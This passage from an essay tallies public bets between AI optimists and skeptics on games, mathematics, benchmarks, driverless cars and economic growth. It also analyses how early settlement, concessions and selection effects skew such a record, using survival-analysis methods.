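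World output would have to grow by 7.2% a year to quadruple in 20 years. At 3% a year, roughly the recent rate, it would multiply by only 1.8. If growth stayed at 3% until 2034, it would then have to exceed 11% a year for a decade. Caplan will judge the result himself and has promised to count production that official statistics might miss, such as machines built in space by AI systems that belong to no country. Karnofsky would also win if a nuclear war halved world output, because the bet's wording doesn't mention AI.

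The writer Freddie deBoer offered to bet Scott Alexander that the US economy would still look normal in February 2029, according to Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*. Alexander did not accept, so the table omits the bet.

### Can't do the work, or slow to be adopted?

Some people attribute the slow results in this area to AI not yet doing the work well enough. Others think it can, but that laws, companies and habits change slowly. These explanations lead to different forecasts, because a better model could quickly improve results if the technology is the obstacle, but even a much better one might not if institutions are.

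Lee's 2010 post gave both technical and legal reasons for doubt about self-driving cars. He doubted that the cars would handle fog, rain and ice, or that a prototype would quickly become a product. He also expected juries to punish manufacturers and regulators to fear new kinds of death more than familiar ones. He wrote that sixteen years might be enough to overcome either the technical or the legal problems, but that the legal problems would have to wait for the technical ones, because policymakers wouldn't seriously take up the question until the cars were about as safe as human drivers.

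Events since then have followed that order fairly closely. Until about 2022 the technology was probably the main obstacle. Christiano could win with any ten cities, so no single regulator could stop him from winning, and he thinks better technology would have made deployment significantly faster. He had underestimated the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough". The pandemic also set ride-hailing back. Christiano guessed that by 2026 Waymo had about a quarter of the ride-hailing market in San Francisco, and reported that people used it because they liked it, so riders at least don't seem slow to adopt it.

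In Washington the main obstacle was political. Waymo expected to be ready to operate there in 2026 if the law allowed, according to *Advancements in Self-Driving Cars*, which argues that the supply of cars now limits growth, apart from regulation in some places. The council's debate over the bill was about jobs and public safety, as Collins reported in *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee* (2026). In a post quoted by Prince Of Petworth in *JLG* (2026), Janeese Lewis George, who was expected to become the next mayor, had called it irresponsible to rush legalization when AI was likely to displace workers. Uber also lobbied against the bill, even though it is Waymo's business partner. Uber argued that the bill would give Waymo a virtual monopoly, according to the newsletter Ride AI.

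Lewis George and Uber both opposed the cars because they expected them to work. If that reaction is common, legal obstacles could grow as the technology improves, at least for a while, and the two explanations would no longer be independent.

Some of the evidence from driving points to causes other than institutions. Even if the bill had passed, Avent would have needed a taxi that would drive about 140 miles to another city, and robotaxi companies have mostly stayed within metropolitan areas. Waymo's head of onboard software told Axios that deploying cars safely at scale takes more than better AI. A reader of Christiano's post made a similar point about technology in general, saying that once engineers solve what everyone thought was the main problem, they find a series of smaller ones. Solving these takes years, and is a separate cause of delay from missing abilities or timid regulators.

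Outside driving, slow adoption looks more plausible, at least for office work. Brynjolfsson and Syverson have argued that a technology like AI follows a "J-curve", in which measured productivity dips while companies spend money on reorganizing and rises only afterwards. The crash bet gives this some support. OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues multiplied within about a year, so companies were willing to buy AI, but growth in output per hour stayed between 2% and 3%. We would see this pattern if companies bought AI quickly but were slow to change how they work, or if the tools were less useful than buyers hoped.

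Most of the bets in the table can't distinguish between the explanations, because the optimist wins only if AI is both capable and widely used. If MacAskill's group loses, the reason could be a lack of either capability or use. Carmack and Atwood's bet comes closest to testing the technology alone, since the optimist needs only one of ten cities to allow driverless cars. A bet on a named city, like Lee's, is more sensitive to local politics. A good test of institutions would be a bet on whether Washington will allow driverless taxis within, say, two years of their reaching ten other cities.

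Comparing two bets can help show whether people keep their jobs because AI lacks ability or because adoption is slow. Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks test what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it, and their deadline falls at the end of the year covered by the unemployment bet. If Brundage and Grilo both win, AI will be able to do very demanding intellectual work while most people keep their jobs. That would point to slow adoption, although AI might also be helping workers instead of replacing them. If Marcus and Grilo both win, which looks more likely, lack of ability would be enough to explain why people kept their jobs, and the bets would provide little evidence about how fast institutions can adopt AI.

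## The count, and one bet that covered seven milestones

Twelve bets are over, or close enough that the likely winner is clear. Optimists have won seven and skeptics five, counting bets that nobody has formally settled. The table uses the entries from the record sheet and names the optimist first.

| Bet | Domain | Made | Deadline | Optimist breaks even at | Status | Winner | Underlying dispute settled too? |
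|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCarthy and others against Levy, chess | Games | 1968 | August 1978 | 50% | Settled | Skeptic | Partly: a machine beat Levy later |
| McCracken against Levy, chess | Games | 1979 | 1984 | 50% | Settled | Skeptic | Partly: as above |
| Cook against Tromp, Go | Games | 1997 | End of 2010 | 50% | Settled | Skeptic | No: the experts' median guess was about right |
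| Yudkowsky against Christiano, Olympiad gold | Mathematics | 2022 | End of 2025 | 12% | Settled | Optimist | Partly: the hardest problem remained unsolved |
| Besiroglu against Litt, research papers | Mathematics | 2025 | March 2030 | 25% | Conceded | Optimist | Partly: models did only some of what mathematicians do |
| Kelvin against Vassar, Olympiad gold | Mathematics | 2023 | 2026 | Odds not stated | Near-settled | Optimist | No: they disagreed about reasoning in general |
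| Alexander against Vitor, image prompts | Language and images | 2022 | June 2025 | 50% | Settled | Optimist | Partly: the winning model was not close to general AI |
| Barnett against Caplan, economics exams | Language and images | 2023 | January 2029 | 50% | Near-settled | Optimist | No: exams don't measure economic effects |
| Christiano against about a dozen people, driverless taxis | Real-world use | 2016 | July 2023 | 50% | Settled | Skeptic | Partly: the taxis came a few years later |
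| Avent against Lee, a driverless trip | Real-world use | 2010 | 2026 | 50% | Near-settled | Skeptic | Partly: local politics mattered as well as technology |
| The trader against Remmelt, AI revenue | Real-world use | 2025 | End of 2026 | 83% | Near-settled | Optimist | No: Remmelt expected a crash by 2029 |
| Tomás B. and Helm-Burger against Barnett and Besiroglu, seven milestones | Several | 2022 | January 2026 and January 2030 | 50% and 75% | Conceded | Optimist | Partly: some of the tests were easier than they looked |

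The last row combines two contracts with different deadlines because both rest on the same seven milestones and ended with the same concessions. The second Olympiad bet, between a forum user called Kelvin and Michael Vassar, is listed as near-settled because neither man seems to have announced the result. Kelvin wrote in *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* that once AI beat humans at mathematics, humans would no longer be better at anything fundamental. Several readers thought a machine could be superb at mathematics and incompetent at most other things, and a medal doesn't settle whether they were right.

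There isn't a plain "yes" anywhere in the final column, so the loser could usually keep a good part of what they had believed.

Nine other bets are open and don't enter the counts.

| Open bet | Domain | Deadline | Optimist breaks even at | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage against Marcus, ten tasks | Language and images | End of 2027 | 91% | Skeptic |
| Kurzweil against Kapor, Turing test | Language and images | End of 2029 | 50% | Optimist, according to forecasters |
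| Manheim against Grilo, unemployment | Real-world use | End of 2027 | 33% | Skeptic |
| Brynjolfsson against Gordon, productivity | Real-world use | End of 2029 | 50% | Optimist, slightly |
| Carmack against Atwood, self-driving cars | Real-world use | January 1, 2030 | 50% | Skeptic |
| MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen against Moll and Ho, US growth | Real-world use | End of 2033 | 20% | Too early to tell |
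| Karnofsky against Caplan, world output | Real-world use | End of 2044 | 17% | Too early to tell |
| Colbourn's bet that AI will kill everyone | Real-world use | End of 2027 | Does not apply | Only the skeptic can be recorded as winning |
| Yudkowsky against Caplan, on the same question | Real-world use | January 1, 2030 | Does not apply | Only the skeptic can be recorded as winning |

The count excludes two bets about rival AI methods because neither side is the optimist. One is Marcus and Young's bet on Waymo and Tesla. The other is Besiroglu and Mike Knoop's bet on deep learning versus program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a program that solves the problem. Their bet appears in the listings beside Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*.

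### Counting the wins three ways

Each cell gives the optimists' wins first.

| Domain | Settled only | Settled and conceded | Settled, conceded and near-settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 0–3 | 0–3 | 0–3 |
| Mathematics | 1–0 | 2–0 | 3–0 |
| Language and images | 1–0 | 1–0 | 2–0 |
| Real-world use | 0–1 | 0–1 | 1–2 |
| Several domains | 0–0 | 1–0 | 1–0 |
| **All bets** | **2–4** | **4–4** | **7–5** |

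Which side leads depends on which bets are counted. Skeptics lead if only settled bets count. Adding the conceded bets makes it a tie, and adding the near-settled ones as well puts the optimists ahead.

The tie also depends on how the bets are counted. Counting Levy's two bets as one would give the optimists a 4–3 lead, as would dropping Christiano's driving bets, which are in the record only as an exception. Listing the two seven-milestone contracts separately would put the optimists ahead 5–4. Excluding Litt's concession because AI had not yet met the terms would put the skeptics ahead 4–3.

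Litt conceded early and Caplan has not, so the count lists their bets in different columns. A loser who waits to concede gains from inflation, which reduces the real value of what he owes, though *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* removes that incentive by adjusting its stakes for consumer prices. Early in 2025, traders on Manifold gave Caplan a 7% chance of winning, so his entry probably won't change.

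The results within most domains are more stable. In all three counts, skeptics won every bet on games, and optimists won every bet on mathematics and on language and images. Skeptics also lead in real-world use, but by only one bet in each count. Without Christiano's row, the widest count would have a 1–1 tie in real-world use, and the other two would have no settled bets there. The optimists' one win in that domain was about the revenue of AI companies, so they have yet to win a bet about cars or robots.

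The results split even more cleanly by date. Skeptics won all five bets made in 2016 or earlier, and optimists won all seven made in 2022 or later. This pattern also holds in every count, but part of it comes from timing, because a skeptic who bet recently may have to wait years to win.

The full table therefore still doesn't separate the effect of a bet's subject from the effect of its date, since both driving bets are old and about physical tasks. Barnett and Besiroglu's bet helps because it put written tests and physical tasks on one list, with the same starting date and deadlines.

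### Two out of seven

In April 2022, Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet that no more than one of seven milestones would be reached. The bet could run to January 1, 2026, at even odds, or to January 1, 2030, at 3:1 in their favor. A user called Tomás B. took the earlier date, with $500 at risk on each side. Nathan Helm-Burger took the later one and risked $1,500 to win $500.

The optimists needed at least two of the seven milestones to be met by 2026. If the milestones had been independent and equally likely, a chance of only about 23% for each would have made even odds fair.

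Barnett soon lost confidence. In the summer of 2022, Google's Minerva model scored over 50% on MATH, a set of high school competition problems. The previous record was 6.9%. Barnett lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to about 50% for the 2026 contract and 25% for the 2030 contract, the break-even point for each. By November he expected to lose. In January 2023 he took the optimist's side in a bet against Caplan, and on March 16 he conceded to Tomás B. and Helm-Burger. Besiroglu did not concede until December 23.

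No milestone had clearly been reached when Barnett conceded the bet. He thought he had not yet lost, but that if he won, it would probably be on a technicality. He was also tired of people declaring that the other side had won. One reader had argued that a British plan to spend £900 million on a supercomputer might satisfy the training-cost milestone, and Barnett had to point out that the terms concerned the cost of a single training run.

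### What AI has achieved since

| Milestone | What the terms required | Reached by January 1, 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | Over 90% without a calculator | Yes, by September 2024 |
| Olympiad gold | A gold medal on questions the AI had not trained on | Yes, in July 2025 |
| MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects | Over 80% in every subject | Not on the literal wording |
| APPS, a set of programming problems | Over 80% of the competition-level problems, with one attempt at each | Unproven |
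| An expensive training run | $1 billion of computing at cloud prices, or 10^30 operations, for one model | Unproven |
| A dishwashing robot | Under 1% errors, at no more than 120% of the average human time | No |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | No |

The public evidence supports the same answers in December 2026.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that the company's o1 model scored 94.8% on MATH. Google and OpenAI both reached gold at the Olympiad, and *Future of Math with AI, According to Mathematicians* (Yang, Mulat and Chen, 2026) also credits at least two models with gold. AI models therefore met two milestones more than five months before the earlier deadline. If nobody had conceded, the bet would now be a settled win for the optimists, and the skeptics' lead among settled bets would be 4–3 instead of 4–2.

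Under the bet's terms, though, the win depends on MATH, and a result doesn't count if the model had trained on the test questions. One reader cited a study that found signs of such contamination. Another was unconvinced, because the researchers had changed the numbers in the problems, which can make them harder for people too. Outsiders can't check what o1 trained on, so a determined skeptic could have disputed the score. But o1's ability was real. Its predecessor, GPT-4o, scored only 60% on MATH, and leaked questions would presumably have helped both models. On the 2024 qualifying exam for the US olympiad, which was much newer than MATH, o1 averaged 74% and GPT-4o 12%.

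By 2024 the leading models averaged around 90% on MMLU, but the milestone failed as worded because the terms required over 80% in every subject, and one subject, virology, is full of mistakes. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, checked 100 virology questions by hand and found errors in 57. The official answer was wrong in about a third of the sample. An AI that knew the right answer to every question would therefore score well below 80% on virology unless it had memorized the wrong official answers, which the bet's rule against cheating forbids.

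Ten leading models of that year scored between 55% and 60% on virology as published, and between 86% and 93% on the sound questions. But the wording was not the only obstacle in 2024, since the best of the ten scored only 76% on the sound questions in college chemistry. AI has almost certainly passed that point by now. Vals AI's *MMLU Pro* (2026) lists a top score of 92% on a harder successor to MMLU, and the company no longer runs the test on new models because so many do well.

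Nobody appears to have published a qualifying score on APPS, although a current model would very likely pass. Barnett had said on Manifold that he would lose unless something weird happened, such as people no longer publishing results on the benchmarks in the bet. Developers do seem to have lost interest in APPS. For o1, OpenAI reported performance on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, but not on APPS.

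The training-run milestone had a similar problem because AI companies rarely disclose what a single run costs. The alternative, a run of 10^30 operations, did not help the optimists because it would cost far more than $1 billion.

The terms for the robot required a public report with error rates and timings for at least ten dishes, and no developer seems to have produced one. Tesla would have had to publish a mistake rate that included every mistake a human prevented, which it doesn't seem to have done. Some of its robotaxis have also needed safety monitors.

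### Barnett's verdict on his own bet

Barnett later called making the bet "really bad in hindsight," even for someone who expected slow progress. Before conceding, he reviewed each milestone and found that he had misjudged nearly all of them.

He had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH as a hard test. When he downloaded it, he estimated that about 80% of the problems needed only routine calculation. The old record of 6.9% came from a version of GPT-2, a small and outdated model, so newer ones were bound to do much better. On APPS, a program could pass all the checks without being correct. The computing used for training had been doubling every six months, and at that rate it would grow 128-fold in another three and a half years. He also now thought Christiano had exaggerated how hard it was to win an Olympiad gold medal.

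He was less persuasive about MMLU. He argued that 80% would not indicate much competence in any subject, because random guessing scores 25%. A reader replied that ordinary people score about 35% and experts about 90%, which makes 80% a respectable result.

Barnett decided that even the driving milestone was too easy, because most people drive well over 100,000 miles in their lives. The dishwashing robot was the only prediction he still considered sound.

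His review holds up well for MATH, the Olympiad and the robot. He was too pessimistic about his chances on the Tesla milestone, which is still unmet four years later. He noticed that APPS might be easier to pass because it accepted bad programs, but missed that MMLU would be harder to pass because it rejected good answers.

Another reader objected more generally that several weak milestones don't make a loss certain, because their outcomes tend to be correlated. Suppose each of the seven had a 70% chance of being reached. If they were independent, the chance of reaching at least two would be 99.6%. If they all depended on the same progress, so that either all of them happened or none did, it would be only 70%. A general slowdown in AI could have prevented all seven, so the bet wasn't hopeless for Barnett just because the individual tests were easy. It also depended on the pace of the whole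 field, which he misjudged.

Barnett resisted this conclusion at first. After Minerva, he wrote that the surprise was how easy MATH had turned out to be, rather than how good language models were. His opponent in the discussion replied that existing models had evidently been more capable than anyone realized, and offered a second bet that replaced MATH with a test Barnett considered fair. Barnett declined, saying he knew of no other good datasets and had been too careless the first time. His refusal makes it harder to believe that the choice of test was the whole problem.

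After the bet, a reader urged him to accept the claim he had set out to challenge, that extremely dangerous AI might be three to seven years away. He refused, with some justification. He had chosen tasks that should be trivial for a general AI and easy for anything close to one. If AI had failed at them, short forecasts would have looked wrong, but a system can pass them and still be far from transforming the world. His median date for an AI that does very well on college exams moved from about 2030 to 2025. He says he was mostly wrong about some tests, but he also made a large change to his median date for an AI that radically changes human life, from about 2070 to 2047.

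### Tests against physical tasks

Leaving aside the training run, which is neither a test nor a physical task, AI has met two of the four tests on their literal wording, or all four if one counts MMLU and APPS as passed in spirit. It has met neither of the physical tasks. A reader looking back in 2025 wrote that all the benchmark and mathematics milestones had been met and the two "real world" ones had not, but the first part is true only on the looser count.

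Either way, the split follows the same pattern as the wider record, in which optimists have won every bet on mathematics, language and images but none on cars or robots. All seven predictions date from the same week, so the age of the bet can't explain this split, and the subject seems to matter as well.

How strongly the split supports this depends on whether AI is counted as having met two of the six milestones or four. If it had met two at random, both would have been tests 40% of the time, so that result is almost no evidence. If it had met four at random, the two left over would have been the physical ones only one time in fifteen.

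At least one person predicted the split in advance. The person whose post provoked the bet wrote in the comments that driving and handling objects require excellent models of the visual world and involve control problems that have little to do with symbolic reasoning, so a dangerous AI might write brilliant software and still drive badly. But the same person named MMLU and APPS as the most likely milestones, and neither has been shown to be met as the bet worded it. Other readers did worse. One expected AI to reach all seven milestones by 2024. Another, who worked with robots, was right that no robot would manage the dishes by 2026, but expected that AI would neither win Olympiad gold nor score 90% on MATH even by 2030.

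Some of the gap may come from measurement. Running a model on a few thousand test questions is cheap, and developers like to publish the scores. Filming a robot handling ordinary dishes until its error rate can be measured reliably takes much longer, and one reader warned in 2022 that the experts might never bother to do it. The driving terms were also unusually narrow because they covered only Tesla. A reader asked Barnett and Besiroglu to include every company's cars, since the big advance might come from Waymo. Waymo's cars might well have met the mistake rate, but the terms also required Tesla's cars to take passengers from any address in the country to any other, which Waymo's still don't do.

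## Why an unfinished record favors the optimists

In the August 2026 growth bet, MacAskill's group can win years before Moll and Ho can. The group wins as soon as an official release shows the required jump in US output per person, so a qualifying quarter in 2030 would settle the bet in 2030. Later revisions to the data would not reopen it. Moll and Ho can win only when the government first publishes its estimate for the last quarter of 2033, which is expected in early 2034 according to the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*.

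Suppose five groups had made bets like this, and the 20% chance implied by the odds was right. On average, the optimists would win one bet and the skeptics four. But any bets settled before 2034 would be wins for the optimists. This is *early-settlement bias*. When one side can win at any time and the other only at the deadline, an unfinished record overstates the first side's share of wins.

### Twenty fair bets

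Suppose twenty bets start on the same day, each on whether AI will do a particular thing within ten years. Each claim has a 50% chance of coming true, and the successes are spread evenly over the decade. After four years, the expected number of successes is 20 × 50% × 4/10, or four.

| Time since the start | Optimists' expected wins | Skeptics' expected wins | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 0 | 18 |
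| 4 years | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| 8 years | 8 | 0 | 12 |
| The day before the deadline | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| After the deadline | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Four wins is the optimists' average after four years, and luck could make it two or seven. The skeptics are certain to have zero, because they have no way to score in that time. Treating the 4–0 score like four coin tosses would therefore wrongly suggest that it had a one in sixteen chance of happening by luck.

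Waiting ten years fixes the problem only if nobody makes new bets. If people made two such bets every January, the optimists would be expected to lead 15.5 to 11 at the end of the twentieth year. The bets at least ten years old would be tied 11–11, and the newer ones would have added 4.5 wins for the optimists and none for the skeptics.

Some bets avoid the bias because they are about a fixed date or period. Brynjolfsson and Gordon's bet depends on average productivity growth over the whole decade. Alexander and Vitor's depended on a test on one particular day.

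### The same bias in forecasts

Forecasters face this problem even when no money is involved. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) simulated 100,000 events and an ideal forecaster who knew the exact probability that each would happen by its deadline. The forecasts looked too low whenever the results were checked early, and matched the outcomes only once all the deadlines had passed.

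Lehmann then looked at 2,018 yes-or-no questions that had been answered on Metaculus by August 2024. One asked whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, and it was in the data only because they had already done so. Only 35 of the questions, under 2%, had a scheduled date still to come, but including them raised the share of events that happened, relative to the forecasts, by about 1.5 percentage points. In the widest count of AI bets, three of the twelve have deadlines still ahead, so the distortion could be much larger.

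An older analysis of AI questions shows that the bias can even reverse a conclusion. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* (Dillon, 2021) covered 41 questions that asked when something would happen. Seven had an answer, and in six of those the event had come earlier than forecasters expected, which made them look too cautious about AI. But Dillon also checked the unanswered questions. Forecasters had given eleven of the 41 events at least a 25% chance of happening by the time of the analysis. The ranges Dillon reports imply that roughly six to eight of the eleven should have happened if the forecasts were right, but only four had. If anything, the forecasters had expected too much. The evidence for this is thin, since commenters thought that one of the events recorded as not having happened perhaps should have counted, but the early answers alone were clearly misleading.

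### Counting only bets whose deadline has passed

The simplest correction is to leave out every bet whose original deadline hasn't passed, even if someone has already won it. This works because whether a bet is counted then depends on a date the parties chose in advance, not on who won. Lehmann recommends the same rule for forecasts, and Metaculus adjusts for the bias in its public track record.

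This removes three optimist wins (Besiroglu's against Litt, Barnett's against Caplan, and the trader's against Remmelt) and no skeptic wins from the widest count of AI bets. The bet on seven milestones stays in because Tomás B.'s contract ended on January 1, 2026, and AI had met two milestones by then. Kelvin's bet against Vassar also stays in because the 2026 Olympiad is over.

| Bets | Optimists' wins | Skeptics' wins |
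|---|---|---|
| Widest count | 7 | 5 |
| Deadline has passed | 4 | 5 |
| Deadline has passed, made in 2016 or earlier | 0 | 5 |
| Deadline has passed, made in 2022 or later | 4 | 0 |

Without the bets that skeptics could not yet have won, the optimists' 7–5 lead becomes a 5–4 lead for the skeptics. That margin is a single bet, and two of the nine results, Kelvin's and Lee's, are still provisional. But the change still shows that the optimists' overall lead depends on the excluded bets.

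The bias doesn't explain the optimists' recent success, however. They won all four of the bets made since 2022 whose deadlines have passed. If skeptics had won any of these bets, their wins would already be on record. Three of the four wins depended on the same Olympiad result, so the four are weaker evidence than independent wins would be, but that problem is separate from timing.

The strict count also has a weakness, because a bet made since 2022 can qualify only if it was short. The four that did all ran for less than four years. Bets on whether AI will change the economy tend to run longer than bets on whether it will pass a test, so the strict count leaves out most of the recent bets on which skeptics might do well.

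As a rough correction for the missing results, assume that whoever is ahead now will win each open bet due by January 2030. The skeptics then gain three wins (Marcus, Grilo and Atwood) and the optimists gain two (Brynjolfsson and Kurzweil), so the optimists' lead in the widest count narrows from 7–5 to 9–8. I wouldn't rely on the exact score, because some of the current leads are slim and this count leaves out the two bets on human extinction.

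### Using the open bets too

Dropping unsettled bets wastes information. If a claim hasn't come true after six years, that is evidence, even if the bet has four years left. Medical researchers have a similar problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive. They usually use the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which, as the tutorial *Survival Analysis Part I* explains, includes each patient's data for as long as the patient is known not to have had the event, in this case death. Other researchers have applied the method to hospital length of stay, where the event is going home.

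For bets, the event is AI doing what the optimist said it would. Suppose there are six bets on similar claims. Three claims came true, after one, three and five years. The other three bets are still open, and began two, four and six years ago. At each success, the estimate asks what share of the bets being followed at that point remained unfulfilled:

*S*(now) = *S*(before) × (1 − *d*/*n*)

Here *S* is the estimated chance that a claim has not yet come true, *d* is the number of claims that have just come true, and *n* is the number of claims being followed just before they did. *S* starts at 1.

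| Years after the bet | Bets being followed | Came true | Share left unfulfilled | Running estimate *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 83% |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 63% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 31% |

By the third year, four bets are left to follow, because one has come true and another is only two years old. The estimated share of claims that have not come true ends at 31%, so a claim of this kind has about a 69% chance of coming true within five years. Counting only the finished bets would give 100%, and counting every open bet as a failure would give 50%.

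The method can't estimate the chance of success over a period longer than the oldest bet has run. After four years, it would correctly estimate that the twenty fair bets had a 20% chance of success within four years, but estimating the chance by year ten would require an assumption about the future pace.

Survival analysis also fits the real record badly. Lehmann points out that it usually studies a population, such as patients or machine parts, whereas forecasts can be about unrelated events. The record includes forecasts about a llama with a bell on its tail and about a quadrupling of world output. Concessions are another problem, because the method assumes that cases that drop out early are otherwise like those that remain. Litt ended his bet because he thought AI was about to succeed. Treating his concession as an ordinary dropout would make AI progress look slower than it is, while treating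 it as a success would make progress look faster.

Better data would help more than better statistics. Lehmann would prefer forecasters to give a probability for each year, so that anyone could score the forecasts at any time. Barnett and Besiroglu came fairly close by offering one set of odds for 2026 and another for 2030. They also offered to replace a long bet with a series of two-year contracts, because they thought a distant payoff gave people a weak incentive. If each contract paid out separately, a skeptic could win some of them before the series ended.

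### Why skeptics concede first

All the early concessions in the record came from skeptics: Barnett, Besiroglu and Litt.

No optimist seems to have done the same. The best candidate was Christiano, who must have expected to lose his bets on driverless taxis well before they were due. But he didn't announce the loss until the month of the deadline, in *Self-driving car bets*. He may have conceded to some of his opponents privately.

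The structure of the bets gives a simpler explanation than skeptics being more gracious losers, though they may also be that. In the example of twenty bets, sixteen are still open after four years, and six of those will come true. An optimist with an open bet still has a 37.5% chance of winning, so has no reason to give up. That chance doesn't fall to 10% until almost the end of the ninth year. A skeptic's chance can collapse much sooner, because a single new model can make the skeptic's loss look inevitable.

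Concessions therefore add to the bias by making optimists' wins come earlier. If every skeptic in the example conceded a year before AI succeeded, the expected score after four years would be 5–0 instead of 4–0. The final score would still be 10–10 if the skeptics were right to concede.

The timing of a concession also depends on temperament. Barnett and Besiroglu took the same side of the same bet and saw the same models, but they conceded nine months apart. Caplan also came to expect that he would lose, but he has not conceded.

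Early concessions are still evidence about AI. A skeptic who concedes early pays money to admit that AI is moving faster than they thought, despite having a strong financial reason to wait. Litt also knew the subject well. In the statement that Marginal Revolution excerpted, he said his published forecasts had changed only slowly, but he no longer thought he had judged even existing models correctly. This doubt about his judgment of existing models is more informative than a general change of mood about the future.

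Conceding may do a bettor little harm, though. Litt told Be Giant that losing was probably better from a scientific point of view, although he would have preferred to keep the money. Barnett's readers praised him for conceding, and that praise may be worth more than a few hundred dollars to someone who writes about forecasting.

A concession can also be wrong, since it rests on the loser's forecast, not on a result. One of the winners of the milestones bet accepted payment but wanted the option of reversing it if AI progress turned out slower after all. Anyone compiling the record can take a similar precaution by checking every conceded bet again at its original deadline. Barnett and Besiroglu's concession has passed that check for the 2026 contract. Litt's can't be checked in full until March 2030, unless AI clearly meets the terms before then.

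### When the skeptic can win early

The bias reverses when a bet is about failure. If twenty people bet that various AI companies would collapse within ten years, with the same probabilities as before, the skeptics would be expected to lead 4–0 after four years. The optimists would have to wait until the deadline to win the bets on companies that survived.

Remmelt's bet on a market crash worked this way. If OpenAI and Anthropic had both fallen short of their revenue thresholds in 2025, he would have won a year before the deadline. The trader on the other side could win only once the deadline passed without a crash.

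The trader's win also became certain early, because the thresholds were for annual revenue, and a company can't lose revenue it has already earned. Early in 2026, a reader of Remmelt and Marcus wrote that Remmelt would lose even if a solar storm knocked out all electronics for the rest of the year.

The strict count still excludes this bet, which shows how crude the rule can be. The trader's win will bring the score to 5–5 when the deadline passes at the end of December.

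## Which bets get made and which get publicized

Once every deadline has passed, early settlement will no longer distort the count, but the count will still include only disagreements that became public bets. If those aren't a fair sample of people's disagreements about AI, the result is a *selection effect*. A disagreement reaches the record only if someone offers a bet, someone else accepts it, the two agree on terms, one of them announces the bet, and somebody writes up the result.

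The 2016 match between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol seems to have produced no bet that met the inclusion rules. Ten months later, though, Yudkowsky mentioned in a comment under a post by Caplan (2017) that he had lost a multi-thousand-dollar bet against AlphaGo. He had taken the same side as the Good Judgment Project's "superforecasters", people with unusually strong forecasting records.

The record leaves this bet out because Yudkowsky named neither the winner nor the odds. Including it would raise the widest count to 8–5 and give the optimists their first win in games and their first in any bet made in 2016 or earlier. The clean split by date therefore depends partly on which losses people happened to write about.

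### Odds that suit both sides

Two people will both want a bet only if its break-even probability lies between their own estimates. Two people who both give AI a 70% chance can't find odds that suit them both, even if everyone else finds their view strange.

Yudkowsky and Christiano bet on whether AI would win an Olympiad gold medal, at odds that favored Yudkowsky if the chance was above about 12%. Both men expected AI to fail. Yudkowsky's win is some evidence that the odds were favorable to him, but it doesn't show that his wider views about AI are right, since people with quite different views could also have put the chance above 12%.

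The two bettors' probabilities also have to differ enough to justify the work of drafting terms and the risk that the loser won't pay. Small disagreements therefore rarely become bets, whichever side is right.

### Offers that went nowhere

Optimists are probably less likely than skeptics to offer bets, because they have a better way to profit from being right. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, recalls that the investment advice he got from people worried about AI safety was mostly bullish, such as "Buy Nvidia", which paid off well. Anyone who followed that advice had little reason to negotiate a $500 bet with a blogger. Skeptics can bet on a fall in share prices, but they have to get the timing right and can lose more than they put in. This explanation is mostly conjecture from incentives, since nobody can count the offers that people never made.

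There is a little more evidence about who refuses offers. In their 2017 bet on extinction, Yudkowsky took $100 from Caplan and promised to repay double, plus inflation. Nobody else took those terms for nine years, according to Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*. Then Greg Colbourn, apparently the person who also bet against Grilo, accepted $250 and agreed to repay $500 plus inflation. (This adds a third bet on extinction to the open list, and again only the skeptic can be recorded as winning.)

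Caplan thinks it is significant that so few people accept. But if we ignore interest, the deal makes financial sense only for someone who puts the chance of extinction by 2030 at 50% or more. Someone who puts it at 20% is already very alarmed and should still refuse.

Skeptics' offers go unanswered too. In 2022, Elon Musk ignored one worth up to $500,000. An unaccepted bet has no winner, though refusing one may look like a defeat. The economist Julian Simon, famous for beating the biologist Paul Ehrlich in a bet on metal prices, later rejected 15 wagers from Ehrlich and a colleague. One of Caplan's readers objected to saying that either side had "won" or "lost" those proposed bets.

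Even willing parties can fail to agree on terms. Rootclaim, a company that publishes analyses of disputed questions, offers to bet $100,000 on its conclusions. In a passage from Astral Codex Ten reproduced in Scene Wiki's *Peter Miller*, Alexander describes negotiating with Rootclaim about vitamin D and COVID. They had a good discussion but never settled the terms. Rootclaim's founder did agree to bet a critic of vaccines, but the two were still choosing judges a year later. Alexander was tempted by another Rootclaim bet but thought $100,000 was too much money, according to Scene Wiki's *Rootclaim*.

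Failures like these don't obviously favor optimists or skeptics. In one case, an optimist missed out on a win from Barnett and Besiroglu's offer to bet on seven milestones. This reader thought that replying to the post was enough to accept the offer, and never settled the details with them.

### deBoer's seventeen conditions

DeBoer made his offer to Alexander in February 2026, with a stake of $5,000. He would win only if all 17 of his conditions for a "normal" US economy held on February 14, 2029. Manifold lists them, and they include these:

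- Unemployment is no higher than 18%.
- Output, after inflation, is between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level.
- The S&P 500 share index has not fallen by more than 60% or risen by more than 225%.
- Employment in professional and business services has not fallen by more than 35%.
- Productivity has not grown by more than 8% in any year, or 20% over the three years.
- No occupational category in the official statistics has lost half its jobs.

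These limits are very wide. Output could grow by 10% a year for three years without breaking the second condition. In a comment on the economist Arnold Kling's post *AI and the Economy*, deBoer explained that it was hard to set thresholds that a disaster unrelated to AI wouldn't cross. The pandemic had pushed unemployment to about 15% only a few years earlier.

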